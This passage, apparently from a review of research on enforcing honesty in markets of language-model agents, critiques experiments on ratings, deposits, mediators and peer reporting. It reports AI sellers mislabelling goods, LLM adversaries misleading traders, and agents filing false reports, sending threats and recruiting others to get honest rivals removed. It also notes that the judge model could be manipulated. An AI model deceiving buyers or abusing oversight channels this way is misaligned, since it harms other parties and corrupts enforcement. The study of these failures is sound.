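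Ratings, like exclusion, can't deter a seller's last fraud, however quickly they appear. A seller can also fake good ratings. If the platform takes a 10% commission, a seller can use a second account to buy its own item for 1, and the review costs it only 0.10. A hundred of these reviews cost 10, while listing the mislabelled item brings in 40. Weighting each rating by the sale price would make fake reviews more expensive, but honest new sellers of cheap goods would then build a reputation more slowly.

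### Evidence from eBay

Human sellers on eBay show some of these problems. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed individual sellers over time and found that after a seller's first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and had much less effect on sales. This fits a model in an earlier version of the paper, in which a seller makes less effort once its record is damaged. When most of a penalty falls on the first offence, it does little to deter a second.

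Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some were probably cheating because they planned to leave, but others may have been failing businesses that could no longer ship on time. The ratings alone are not enough to tell the two apart. The earlier version also found evidence consistent with sellers building a reputation by collecting good ratings as buyers before they started to sell.

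Honest buyers may also be afraid to complain. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could retaliate against a buyer's negative rating with one of their own. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan report in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that overall marketplace quality improved after eBay stopped this. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that more accurate eBay ratings improved outcomes, mainly because existing sellers behaved better rather than because bad ones left.

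Even flawed ratings seem better than none. In Saeedi (2019), *Reputation and adverse selection*, a model fitted to eBay data predicts that low-quality sellers would gain market share if eBay removed its reputation system. Hui, Saeedi, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, report that eBay's buyer protection programme, which added a guarantee to the ratings, raised seller quality, drove out more low-quality sellers and increased total welfare by an estimated 2.9%. The reputation badge that eBay gives good sellers then earned a smaller premium, presumably because buyers with a guarantee need the badge less.

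### What a deposit adds

A deposit is money that the seller gives the enforcer in advance and forfeits if a buyer proves a violation. The enforcer already holds the money, so a deposit still works in the last round.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose how many high- and low-quality goods to make and how to label them. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying. They could then leave a good or bad rating, which became public after a delay.

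A high-quality item cost 4 to make, sold for 8 and was worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality item cost 2, sold for 3 and was worth 4. The platform fixed the prices according to the label. In half of the markets, sellers could also attach a deposit to a listing, 8 for an item labelled high quality and 2 for one labelled low. A buyer could pay a fee of 1 to challenge the label, and received the deposit if the label was false.

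| Sale | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, labelled high | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, labelled low | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, labelled high, no successful challenge | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality, labelled high, deposit forfeited | −2 | 3 |

A false label earns the seller 8 − 2 = 6, and a successful challenge turns this into 6 − 8 = −2. If buyers challenge a falsely labelled item with probability p, the seller expects 6 − 8p. An honest sale of a high-quality item earns 4, so honesty pays better when

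6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4.

This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 8. Lei and colleagues derive the same threshold in an appendix. But it compares one false sale with one honest one, and a seller also has to decide how to spend its production budget of 18 a round. The budget pays for nine low-quality items but only four high-quality ones. Nine false sales earn 9(6 − 8p) and four honest ones earn 16, so honest selling earns more only if p is above about 0.53. A designer who used the one-in-four threshold would set the deposit too low for sellers who can make cheap goods in bulk.

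A buyer who receives a falsely labelled item gains 8 by challenging, for a fee of 1, so a calculating buyer would always challenge and p would be 1.

### What the GPT-4o sellers did

Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. The table shows averages per run, including for markets where the researchers put sellers under financial pressure.

| Condition | False sales | All sales | Sellers' profit | Buyers' net benefit |
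|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure, ratings only | 45.8 | 357.0 | 1,234 | 776 |
| No pressure, ratings and deposits | 14.0 | 461.6 | 1,625 | 1,485 |
| Higher platform fees, ratings only | 7.4 | 481.2 | 1,506 | 1,432 |
| Higher platform fees, ratings and deposits | 0.0 | 446.2 | 1,584 | 1,584 |
| Price war, ratings only | 9.8 | 479.4 | 1,449 | 1,351 |
| Price war, ratings and deposits | 8.0 | 526.2 | 1,530 | 1,450 |
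| Debt crisis, ratings only | 9.6 | 444.0 | 1,543 | 1,447 |
| Debt crisis, ratings and deposits | 1.0 | 453.6 | 1,575 | 1,565 |

Without pressure, the option of a deposit cut false sales from 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' net benefit nearly doubled. Lei and colleagues conclude that the threat of losing the deposit made sellers more honest and shifted their reasoning from repairing their reputation towards quality.

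The payoffs suggest a different explanation, because they show no sign that any seller lost a deposit. With deposits available and no pressure, sellers made 364.6 honest high-quality sales, 83 honest low-quality sales and 14 false ones per run. At profits of 4, 1 and 6 per sale, these add up to exactly the reported total of 1,625.4, which would be lower if buyers had won any challenges. Buyers' net benefit also matches to the decimal if there were no challenges, as do the figures for the three kinds of pressure. Perhaps the sellers who lied posted no deposit, or buyers did not challenge them, or the reported totals leave out the forfeited money.

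Theory predicts the first possibility for this market. The deposit was voluntary, and the buyers bought every item on sale, regardless of the seller's rating or whether the item came with a deposit. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller would then lie without posting a deposit and keep the 6. They also acknowledge that ratings could not affect sales, so a calculating seller would have lied every time in the market with ratings only. The sellers lied much less than that, but their prompts stated that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that buyers might not buy everything. The sellers therefore had reasons to protect their ratings, though these reasons turned out to be false.

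This makes the ratings-only market a poor test of reputation, since a bad rating had no consequences for the seller. The comparison is in effect between two sets of instructions, one of which described a deposit and a penalty for lying. The result is useful evidence about wording, but we can learn little from it about what would happen once sellers discovered that they could lie without a deposit and still sell everything.

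Most of the increase in welfare also came from sellers spending more of their production budget, rather than from the fall in lying. An honest high-quality sale creates a total welfare of 8 for the buyer and seller, while a false sale creates only 2. With deposits, sellers made about 149 more honest high-quality sales per run, which accounts for more than the whole gain. They paid for most of these with money they left unspent when there were only ratings. They spent about 64% of their production budget with ratings only and about 92% with deposits. The deposit rules did not give sellers more to spend, and it is unclear why they held back without deposits.

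### When a voluntary deposit works

A voluntary deposit can still separate honest sellers from liars if buyers refuse anything labelled high quality that comes without a deposit, and challenge every false label. An honest seller gets its deposit back, while a liar loses 2 on each sale if it posts a deposit and has no customers if it doesn't. Lei and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium. Without deposits, careful buyers would avoid all goods labelled high quality, and sellers would earn only 9 a round from honestly labelled low-quality goods. With deposits, sellers could earn 16 a round from high-quality goods, provided the deposit leaves them enough money for production.

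Neither the GPT-4o buyers nor the GPT-5.1 consumers in the credence goods market were careful in this sense. The GPT-5.1 consumers chose cheap experts whose prices gave them a reason to cheat. A platform that can't rely on its buyers to be careful could require the deposit for anything labelled high quality.

The simulation also compared each challenged label with the item's true quality, so every challenge was decided correctly. On a real platform, a buyer might swap the item for a worse one and then challenge. Let e be the chance that such a false challenge succeeds. If buyers routinely challenge honest sales, the seller's condition becomes p − e > 1/4, as with any other false positive. A dishonest buyer pays a fee of 1 for an expected reward of 8e, so challenging honest sellers is profitable whenever e is above 1/8. Raising the fee would discourage false challenges, but also some honest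 ones. The platform could instead keep part of each forfeited deposit, which lowers the reward for a false challenge without reducing the seller's penalty for lying.

The design comes from an earlier experiment with human buyers. Unlike a complaint-based reputation penalty, such as the one Yang and colleagues tested, a deposit requires someone to investigate individual sales, so it suits goods whose quality an inspector can establish.

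### Sellers under financial pressure

In the runs under pressure, Lei and colleagues started by posting a message to the sellers about higher platform fees, price cuts by competitors, or a loan payment due in seven days that was four times the money in the seller's account. Costs and prices in the market stayed the same, so the messages were the only source of pressure.

With ratings only, sellers made between 7 and 10 false sales per run under pressure from a debt crisis, compared with 46 without it. Only sellers in the runs under pressure could send one another messages, which is a more likely reason for the drop than the debt crisis. Lei and colleagues mention this difference but did not run markets with messages and no pressure, so the effect of the pressure is unknown.

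The deposit nearly eliminated false sales under two of the three kinds of pressure but made little difference in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits are least effective when pressure squeezes profit margins. However, margins in the simulation did not change, and false sales in the price war varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 8 around a mean of 8) that five runs can't establish much. Deposits left sellers and buyers better off under all three kinds of pressure, but by much less than in the runs without pressure.

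The researchers also asked sellers in the ratings-only market hypothetical questions. Asked what they would do if the market were about to close and delete their reputation, all of them chose to sell low-quality goods. A last-round argument often predicts this, but the question didn't mention false labels, and selling low-quality goods under an accurate label would be honest. Fewer sellers chose to exploit the delay before ratings appeared (16%) or the period at the start when buyers knew nothing about them (43%). These answers are weaker evidence than the sales because they had no consequences for the sellers.

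### Reviews and payment in a code market

Ratings mattered more in a market where agents did not buy everything on offer. *House Rules* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a test environment where language-model agents play in a poker tournament, buy and sell code, and talk in a public chat. The researchers changed one rule at a time and kept the task the same.

When public reviews were removed, purchases over three hours fell from 12.2 to 2.5, although the agents had the same cooperative instructions. This suggests that agents use reviews to decide whether to buy at all. A market can therefore lose most of its trade when its reviews disappear, even if no seller becomes less honest. But purchases don't measure honesty, and more purchases would be bad for buyers if the reviews were false.

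Payment rules had a similar effect. In the original version, the buyer's money went to the seller. When the researchers credited the seller without charging the buyer, purchases rose from 12.2 to 32.0. Free purchases would also let sellers buy their own goods at no cost to collect good reviews, so a platform that subsidises trade to attract agents may make its ratings less reliable.

The tournament's scoring also mattered. When the rule scored agents by final placement, a pattern the paper calls "extreme laddering" appeared in 19 of 291 cases, about 25 times as often as expected by chance. An agent's conduct in a market may thus depend on how someone outside the market measures success. For example, a principal who ranks its selling agents against one another may be rewarding conduct that the marketplace penalises.

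### A mediator that carries out the trade

A third party can also take over the exchange itself. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared this with several other institutions in a market of 18 traders run by DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could make one of three goods and benefited only from the other two. Making a unit lowered a trader's payoff by 1, and receiving a unit it needed raised its payoff by 3. Traders bartered with 7 to 9 neighbours, and a trader who received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The prompts told the traders to care only about their own total payoff.

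Each market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers added 4 programs that always cheated. They added 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. In every market, traders could send messages and had a record of how their own past partners had behaved. Seven of the eight markets had one further institution. The table shows honest traders' average total payoff over the rounds.

| Institution | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
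|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Traders can change neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator with rising fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court for complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Traders can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

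Traders with access to a mediator started by proposing rules for it and voting on them. For each trade, either side could then hand over its part to the mediator for free. If both did, the mediator carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. This is regimentation that traders choose for each trade. Traders used the mediator for 58% of trades, and the rest went through without any cheating. Ng and Shen suggest that having the mediator available deterred cheating in those trades.

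Honest traders earned 29% more with the mediator than with messages only. The market with the mediator was already ahead before the first cheating program arrived, so the mediator did more than keep cheats out. The market with messages only also held up fairly well, losing about 11% between the first 50 rounds and the last. Its traders did not end up cheating one another, contrary to Ng and Shen's initial view of agents without formal institutions. Each trader's record of its own partners may have been enough to maintain some trust, as in the theory of repeated games.

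The public reputation score did worse than messages only. One likely weakness is its formula, which multiplies the old score by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the latest trade was honest. Newcomers started with a perfect score of 1, so a trader that relied on the score would have fully trusted a new cheat. After cheating five times in a row, a newcomer still had 0.59. But this can't explain why the market with the score was already doing worse before there were any cheating programs.

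The court resembled the law merchant's, except that it could enforce its judgements. Filing a complaint cost 1, and an invalid complaint brought a further fine of 2. If the complaint was valid, the guilty trader paid 5 and the victim received 3, which was 2 more than the fee. According to Ng and Shen, the fee and the fine discouraged traders from complaining, and few cheats faced a complaint. If so, an award that exceeds the cost of complaining, which is all the theory requires, was not enough, and a designer may have to make complaining much more attractive to language models.

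Contracts failed for another reason. They involved several steps, and traders completed only 2,717 trades with them, compared with 12,563 with messages only and 8,330 with the mediator. Traders also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, even though they lost 6 for each breach.

Ng and Shen ran each market only once, so small differences between institutions may be due to chance. The gap between the mediator and the court is large and would probably appear again if the markets were rerun, but the order of contracts, reputation and messages might change.

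### Attacks on the mediated market

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheating programs with adversaries run by DeepSeek-V3 and tried six sets of instructions for them. The strongest attack combined misleading messages with offers intended to waste honest traders' effort. It lowered their total payoff from 1,556 to 1,350, a loss of 13.3%, and trade went on throughout. The mediator could guarantee a trade once two traders had agreed to it, but it could not help them decide whom to trust. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest traders made 28.5% fewer trades with one another than they had against the simple programs.

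Ng and Shen call the mediator "adversarially robust", meaning that honest traders still have a positive total payoff under the strongest attack, relative to a market without the mediator under the same attack. The total payoff stayed positive under the attacks Ng and Shen tried, but they did not run the attack on a market without the mediator, so the comparison is missing. The size of the 13.3% loss is also uncertain. The first and weakest set of instructions raised honest traders' payoff by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to extra trade with the adversaries. If single runs can differ by that much for other reasons, the loss could be partly chance.

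A real mediator would need more power than the law merchant's judge had. It would have to hold both sides' goods briefly, and a dishonest mediator could keep them. In the simulation, the software that ran the market acted as the mediator, so it could not steal, make mistakes or charge a fee.

The simulated goods also had no hidden quality. A mediator of this kind would exchange the mislabelled item for the buyer's 100 as agreed, and the buyer would discover what was in the parcel only afterwards. The mediator could instead hold the payment until the buyer had checked the item. With the prices from TruthMarketTwin, a seller caught with a false label would then miss out on the payment of 8 after spending 2 to make the item, and would end up with −2 if it didn't get the item back. That is the same loss as with a deposit of 8, but the seller wouldn't have to put up money in advance. The seller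 would have to wait longer to be paid, and if it disputed the buyer's complaint, the mediator would have to judge who was right.

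## Peer reporting and peer punishment

A mediator settling a disputed delivery often has to rely on other agents to learn what happened, because only they saw it. The buyer opened the parcel, and rival sellers can tell which claims about a product are implausible. If 64 agents each publish one post a round, a platform that inspects everything has to read 960 posts in 15 rounds. If agents report what looks wrong, it only has to read the posts they report. Institutions can also get evidence from insiders by offering leniency to cartel members who confess.

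Relying on peers causes two problems. Reporting or punishing takes time or money, while the whole market benefits, so each agent would rather leave the work to others. The agents best placed to notice a violation are also often competitors of the accused agent, and they gain from its removal even if it did nothing wrong. Buyers' ratings suffer less from this second problem, since most buyers don't sell the same goods. It is hard to solve both problems at once, because paying for reports will bring in more false ones, while penalising mistaken reports will discourage honest agents from reporting.

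### Three competitive settings

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested how competing language-model agents use a reporting channel in three simulated settings, each lasting 15 rounds. Any agent could report any other at no cost. The penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing.

- **Social media marketing.** Between 16 and 64 agents each advertise a product in one post a round. Each of 64 simulated users votes for a favourite post or abstains, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The norms, adapted from Meta's advertising rules, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
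- **Chatbot competition.** The software pairs agents at random, and both agents in a pair answer the same user request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner earns 1. The norms come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.
- **Fishery.** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that can hold 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 a round. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches. Once fishing has reduced the stock to half the lake's capacity, it grows back by 225 fish a round, so 20 agents could catch about 11 each indefinitely. If all 20 caught as many as they could, the lake would be empty after two rounds of fishing.

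Half of the agents in each run were compliant and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt produced the non-compliant agents in four ways, all using versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weights model from Alibaba. They finetuned one version on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to advertising, fishing or reporting. Its compliant counterpart had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. The other three versions differed only in their prompts. One told the agent to win at any cost and ignore ethics, a second also hinted that norm enforcement can be used to get rid of competitors, and a third explicitly told it to use reports for this. The compliant agents in these runs had a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations.

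### Why reports were false in two settings and accurate in the third

Ye and Steinhardt began with a platform that removes any agent as soon as another reports it. In the marketing and chatbot settings, most reports by the finetuned non-compliant agents were false, and the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. Some of the non-compliant agents explained their motives in their written reasoning. One decided to report a rival because the rival's post about a loudspeaker might draw customers away. A few also sent private messages threatening competitors or asking other agents to report them.

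In the fishery, most of the finetuned agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, which leads agents to report different targets in different settings. In the marketing setting, users' votes go to whichever agents remain, so removing an honest rival is as useful as removing a dishonest one. In the fishery, a rival that catches 100 fish does far more damage to the others than one that catches 11, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the overfisher.

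This fits the overall pattern, but some details suggest that the agents were not calculating very carefully. In the marketing setting, removing an average rival gains each remaining agent about 0.27 votes a round with 16 agents, but only about 0.016 with 64. A calculating agent would file more false reports in the smaller market, yet the rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of agents. In the chatbot setting, an agent plays one match a round however many rivals remain, so removing an average rival doesn't increase its expected wins, though it may improve its place on the leaderboard.

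The chatbot prompt may also have given agents the idea of filing false reports. Agents in early trials rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added a sentence telling all agents to think about how to improve their standing on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. The marketing prompt had no such sentence, so the false reports there are better evidence that the agents came up with the strategy themselves.

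Agents in the fishery may also have found it easier to report accurately, because they could all see what the others had caught. Differences in the share of violators explain only part of the pattern. In a sample of transcripts, the model that judged violations flagged 31% of agents in the marketing setting, 56% in the chatbot setting and 55% in the fishery. Random reports would have been wrong more often in marketing, but about equally often in the other two settings.

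In the fishery, agents prompted to win at any cost filed false reports far more often than the finetuned agents did, and within three rounds most agents were gone. The main results for finetuned agents held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI.

### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared this platform with four others that do more to check reports or to weigh who filed them.

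1. **Remove on report** ("Naive"). Any report removes its target.
2. **Check first** ("Checked"). A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the target's last three rounds of activity and the reporter's stated reason. It gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 leads to removal. Every report costs the platform a check, and an agent whose report fails can simply file another.
3. **Remove the false reporter** ("Backfire"). The same model checks each report, but if it rejects one, the platform removes the agent that filed it. An honest mistake costs as much as a deliberate lie.
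4. **Weight by reliability** ("RepVote"). Each agent has a reliability score, which starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and it checks the target once the total reaches 2/3. It then updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total.
5. **Weight with escalating penalties** ("EscRepVote"). This works like RepVote, except that a false report lowers the reporter's score by more than a valid one raises it, and each further false report counts for more than the last.

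Under the last two, an agent that files a false report loses influence but stays in the market. A single report from a new agent triggers a check, while an agent with a poor record has to report the same target repeatedly or have other agents report that target too. Peers decide only what the platform checks, and the small model still gives the verdict.

### Calculating reliability

The reliability score has the form

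ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + φ),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the model has accepted and φ is the weight of those it has rejected. A new agent has v = φ = 0, so it starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. If f is the number of rejected reports, the three versions set φ as follows:

- Equal weights: φ = f.
- Threefold weights: φ = 3f.
- Escalating weights: φ = 3(1 + 2 + … + f) = 3f(f + 1)/2.

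Suppose an agent has filed ten valid and ten false reports. The numerator is 12 in each case.

| Weights | φ | Reliability | Reports it needs to trigger a check alone | Reliability in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 12/23 = 0.52 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Threefold | 30 | 12/43 = 0.28 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Escalating | 165 | 12/178 = 0.07 | 10 | 0 |

The last column assumes that half of the agent's reports continue to be false. With equal weights, an agent can keep most of its influence by mixing true reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. Threefold weights make this harder, but the agent's score still settles at a fixed level, while with escalating weights it keeps falling. Since an agent can report the same target only once a round, the agent in the last row would need ten of the 15 rounds to get one rival checked.

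Escalation also affects honest agents whose reports the model wrongly rejects. A single rejected report lowers a new agent's score from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent then needs six valid reports to recover, compared with two under equal weights. Suppose an agent files only true reports but the model rejects one in five. Its score stays close to 0.8 with equal weights, but with escalating weights it is 0.50 after ten reports and 0.20 after fifty. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but on a platform that runs for years, the most active honest reporters would end up with almost no influence. The platform could avoid this by letting old rejections expire.

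### Which agents the platforms removed

The table shows how well each platform separated violators from compliant agents, averaged over eight runs per setting. Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the rounds, then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better. The highest score in each row is in bold.

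| Setting and non-compliant agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing: finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing: told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing: hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing: told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot: finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
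| Chatbot: told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot: hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot: told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery: finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery: told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery: hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
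| Fishery: told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Removing agents based on peer reports alone did worse than chance in five of the twelve cases. Checking the reports before removing agents helped in eleven cases and made no difference in the other. Checking worked best in the marketing and chatbot settings when agents were told only to win, and did little in the fishery against agents with hostile prompts.

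Backfire did best in five of the six cases where the prompt suggested or ordered false reports, because it quickly removed agents that filed many of them. But it had the lowest score in the table, 0.72, against finetuned agents in the chatbot setting. Compliant agents sometimes report by mistake, and the small model sometimes rejects true reports, so Backfire removes honest agents even when there is little abuse.

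RepVote had the highest score of all in the fishery with finetuned agents, where most reports were accurate, but it did much worse when agents were told to abuse reports. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven cases and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt recommend it to designers who don't know what kind of adversary to expect. EscRepVote also used less computing for checks than Checked in eight cases, but 71% more in the marketing setting when agents were told to abuse reports.

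The score depends more on how accurately a platform removes violators than on how many it removes. Suppose platform A removes 20% of violators and 5% of compliant agents, while platform B removes 90% and 40%, each at a steady ratio throughout. Platform A scores 4 and platform B scores 2.25, even though A leaves 80% of violators in the market. A designer should therefore also look at how many violators remain, especially since Ye and Steinhardt note that EscRepVote sometimes removes them more slowly. The score also doesn't measure deterrence, because it counts only removals and not whether the threat of removal made the other agents behave better.

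### The model as judge

The four platforms that check reports rely on Qwen3-0.6B to do so, which Ye and Steinhardt chose because a larger model would be too expensive to run at scale. The model reads the target's posts and the reporter's accusation, so either party could try to manipulate it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could attack the model directly, but they did not test such an attack.

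A larger model, GPT-5 Mini, judged afterwards which agents had actually broken a norm. Ye and Steinhardt compared its judgments with those of GPT-5.4, which read full transcripts using an analysis tool called Docent. The two models agreed on 89% of agents in the marketing setting and about 81% in each of the other two settings. In most disagreements, GPT-5 Mini had missed a violation, so Ye and Steinhardt describe their violation rates as conservative.

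The same errors make false reports look more common than they were, because a report counts as false if GPT-5 Mini did not flag its target. GPT-5.4 classified 13% of the unflagged agents in the marketing setting, 28% in the chatbot setting and 37% in the fishery as having broken a norm, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between compliant and non-compliant reporters, since the same model classified the targets of both.

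GPT-5 Mini could read the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions, while Qwen3-0.6B saw only their actions. Qwen3-0.6B's limited view is realistic, since a platform usually cannot read an outside agent's reasoning. But some agents may count as violators because of evidence a platform would not usually have.

### Paying to punish

Reports in these experiments were free, so agents had little reason to leave reporting to others. Economists usually study this free-rider problem with a public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it costs the contributor a net 0.6 and gives the other three 1.2 between them. After seeing the contributions, players can punish one another, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target.

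A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 12, and the other three must spend 4 tokens on punishment to cancel that gain. If the player then contributes fully, each of the others receives 8 more tokens a round. All three therefore gain if one of them pays the 4 tokens, but each would prefer that someone else did. Nobody gains by paying in the last round. Kandori's cheated traders face a similar problem, since they lose future trade if they retaliate.

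People often punish their peers. Citing experiments by Fehr and Gächter (2002) and by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the option to punish raised human players' final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

### Choosing an institution with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would choose to face such penalties. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent gave the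 recipient 1 token if it was a reward or took away 3 if it was a punishment.

The design follows a human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), whose results are in the first row.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
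| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The o1 and o3 models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other models. In some of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

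The data support the first part of this more than the second. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison may reflect other features of their training. Contributions by o3-mini also rose with the amount of reasoning, though the high-effort version had only one run. The experiment dates from January to March 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it tested several times.

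People mostly punished, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Rewards are an expensive way to enforce contributions. In a group of seven, a member who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens keeps an extra 15.4. The others can cancel that gain with about 5 tokens of punishment. To cancel it with rewards, they would need to give each contributor 15.4 tokens more than they give a free rider, and do so every round. The threat of punishment costs nothing if everyone complies.

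Punishment destroys tokens, while a reward only moves them from one player to another. With high effort, o3-mini earned 37.0 tokens a round. With the same contributions but no punishment, it would have earned about 47.5, and it would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o had the highest payoff and almost never punished, although it nearly always chose the group with sanctions. We therefore cannot infer from a model's choice of institution whether it will enforce anything there.

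### Newer tests of punishment

More recent experiments use the simpler game, without a choice of institution, so they do not directly replicate this result. In most of the models tested, punishment did not raise contributions.

Teo ran the four-player game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weights models. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, though the largest model tended to punish low contributors. People in some societies also punish high contributors, with free riders taking revenge on those who punished them, but Teo found almost no sign of revenge among the models.

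Penalties like these fail the deterrence condition whatever their size. With false positives, the condition is (p − e)S ≥ g. If agents punish contributors as often as free riders, p − e is zero. If they punish contributors more often, a larger penalty makes contributing even less attractive.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar effect in a wider set of small open-weights models. Punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. Without punishment, people's contributions usually decline, but several of these models contributed nearly everything by the last round, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions but could easily lower them. This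 limit does not explain Teo's results, because contributions without punishment in that study were between 8 and 16 tokens out of 20.

At least one model behaved more like people. In a public goods task in *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents used punishment in every run, and their final-round contributions were always higher than without it. They punished at the start and then kept contributing without further punishment, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was credible. The effect of peer punishment therefore seems to depend on the model, and a platform open to any agent does not control which models its users bring.

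### Punishment, imitation and voting

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at the agents conference AAMAS in 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues combined punishment with two other ways of maintaining a norm. Agents fished from a shared stock without being told how their actions affected their payoffs. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, see how well their peers did and imitate them, and propose and vote on a norm for the whole group. A run ended when the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

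Gupta and colleagues first used ten simple programs instead of language models. These programs punished agents that caught more than the group's limit, and tended to copy the strategies of richer peers. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the fish stock ran out sooner. This is to be expected, because overfishing then brings in more and more programs copy it. The result matches the finding that people cooperate less without punishment.

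They then ran the simulation with seven language models for up to 50 rounds. Here they removed imitation, voting or both, but never punishment. The table shows how long groups lasted on average with the three models used for this comparison.

| Version, all with punishment | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither imitation nor voting | 16.2 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
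| Both | about 23 |

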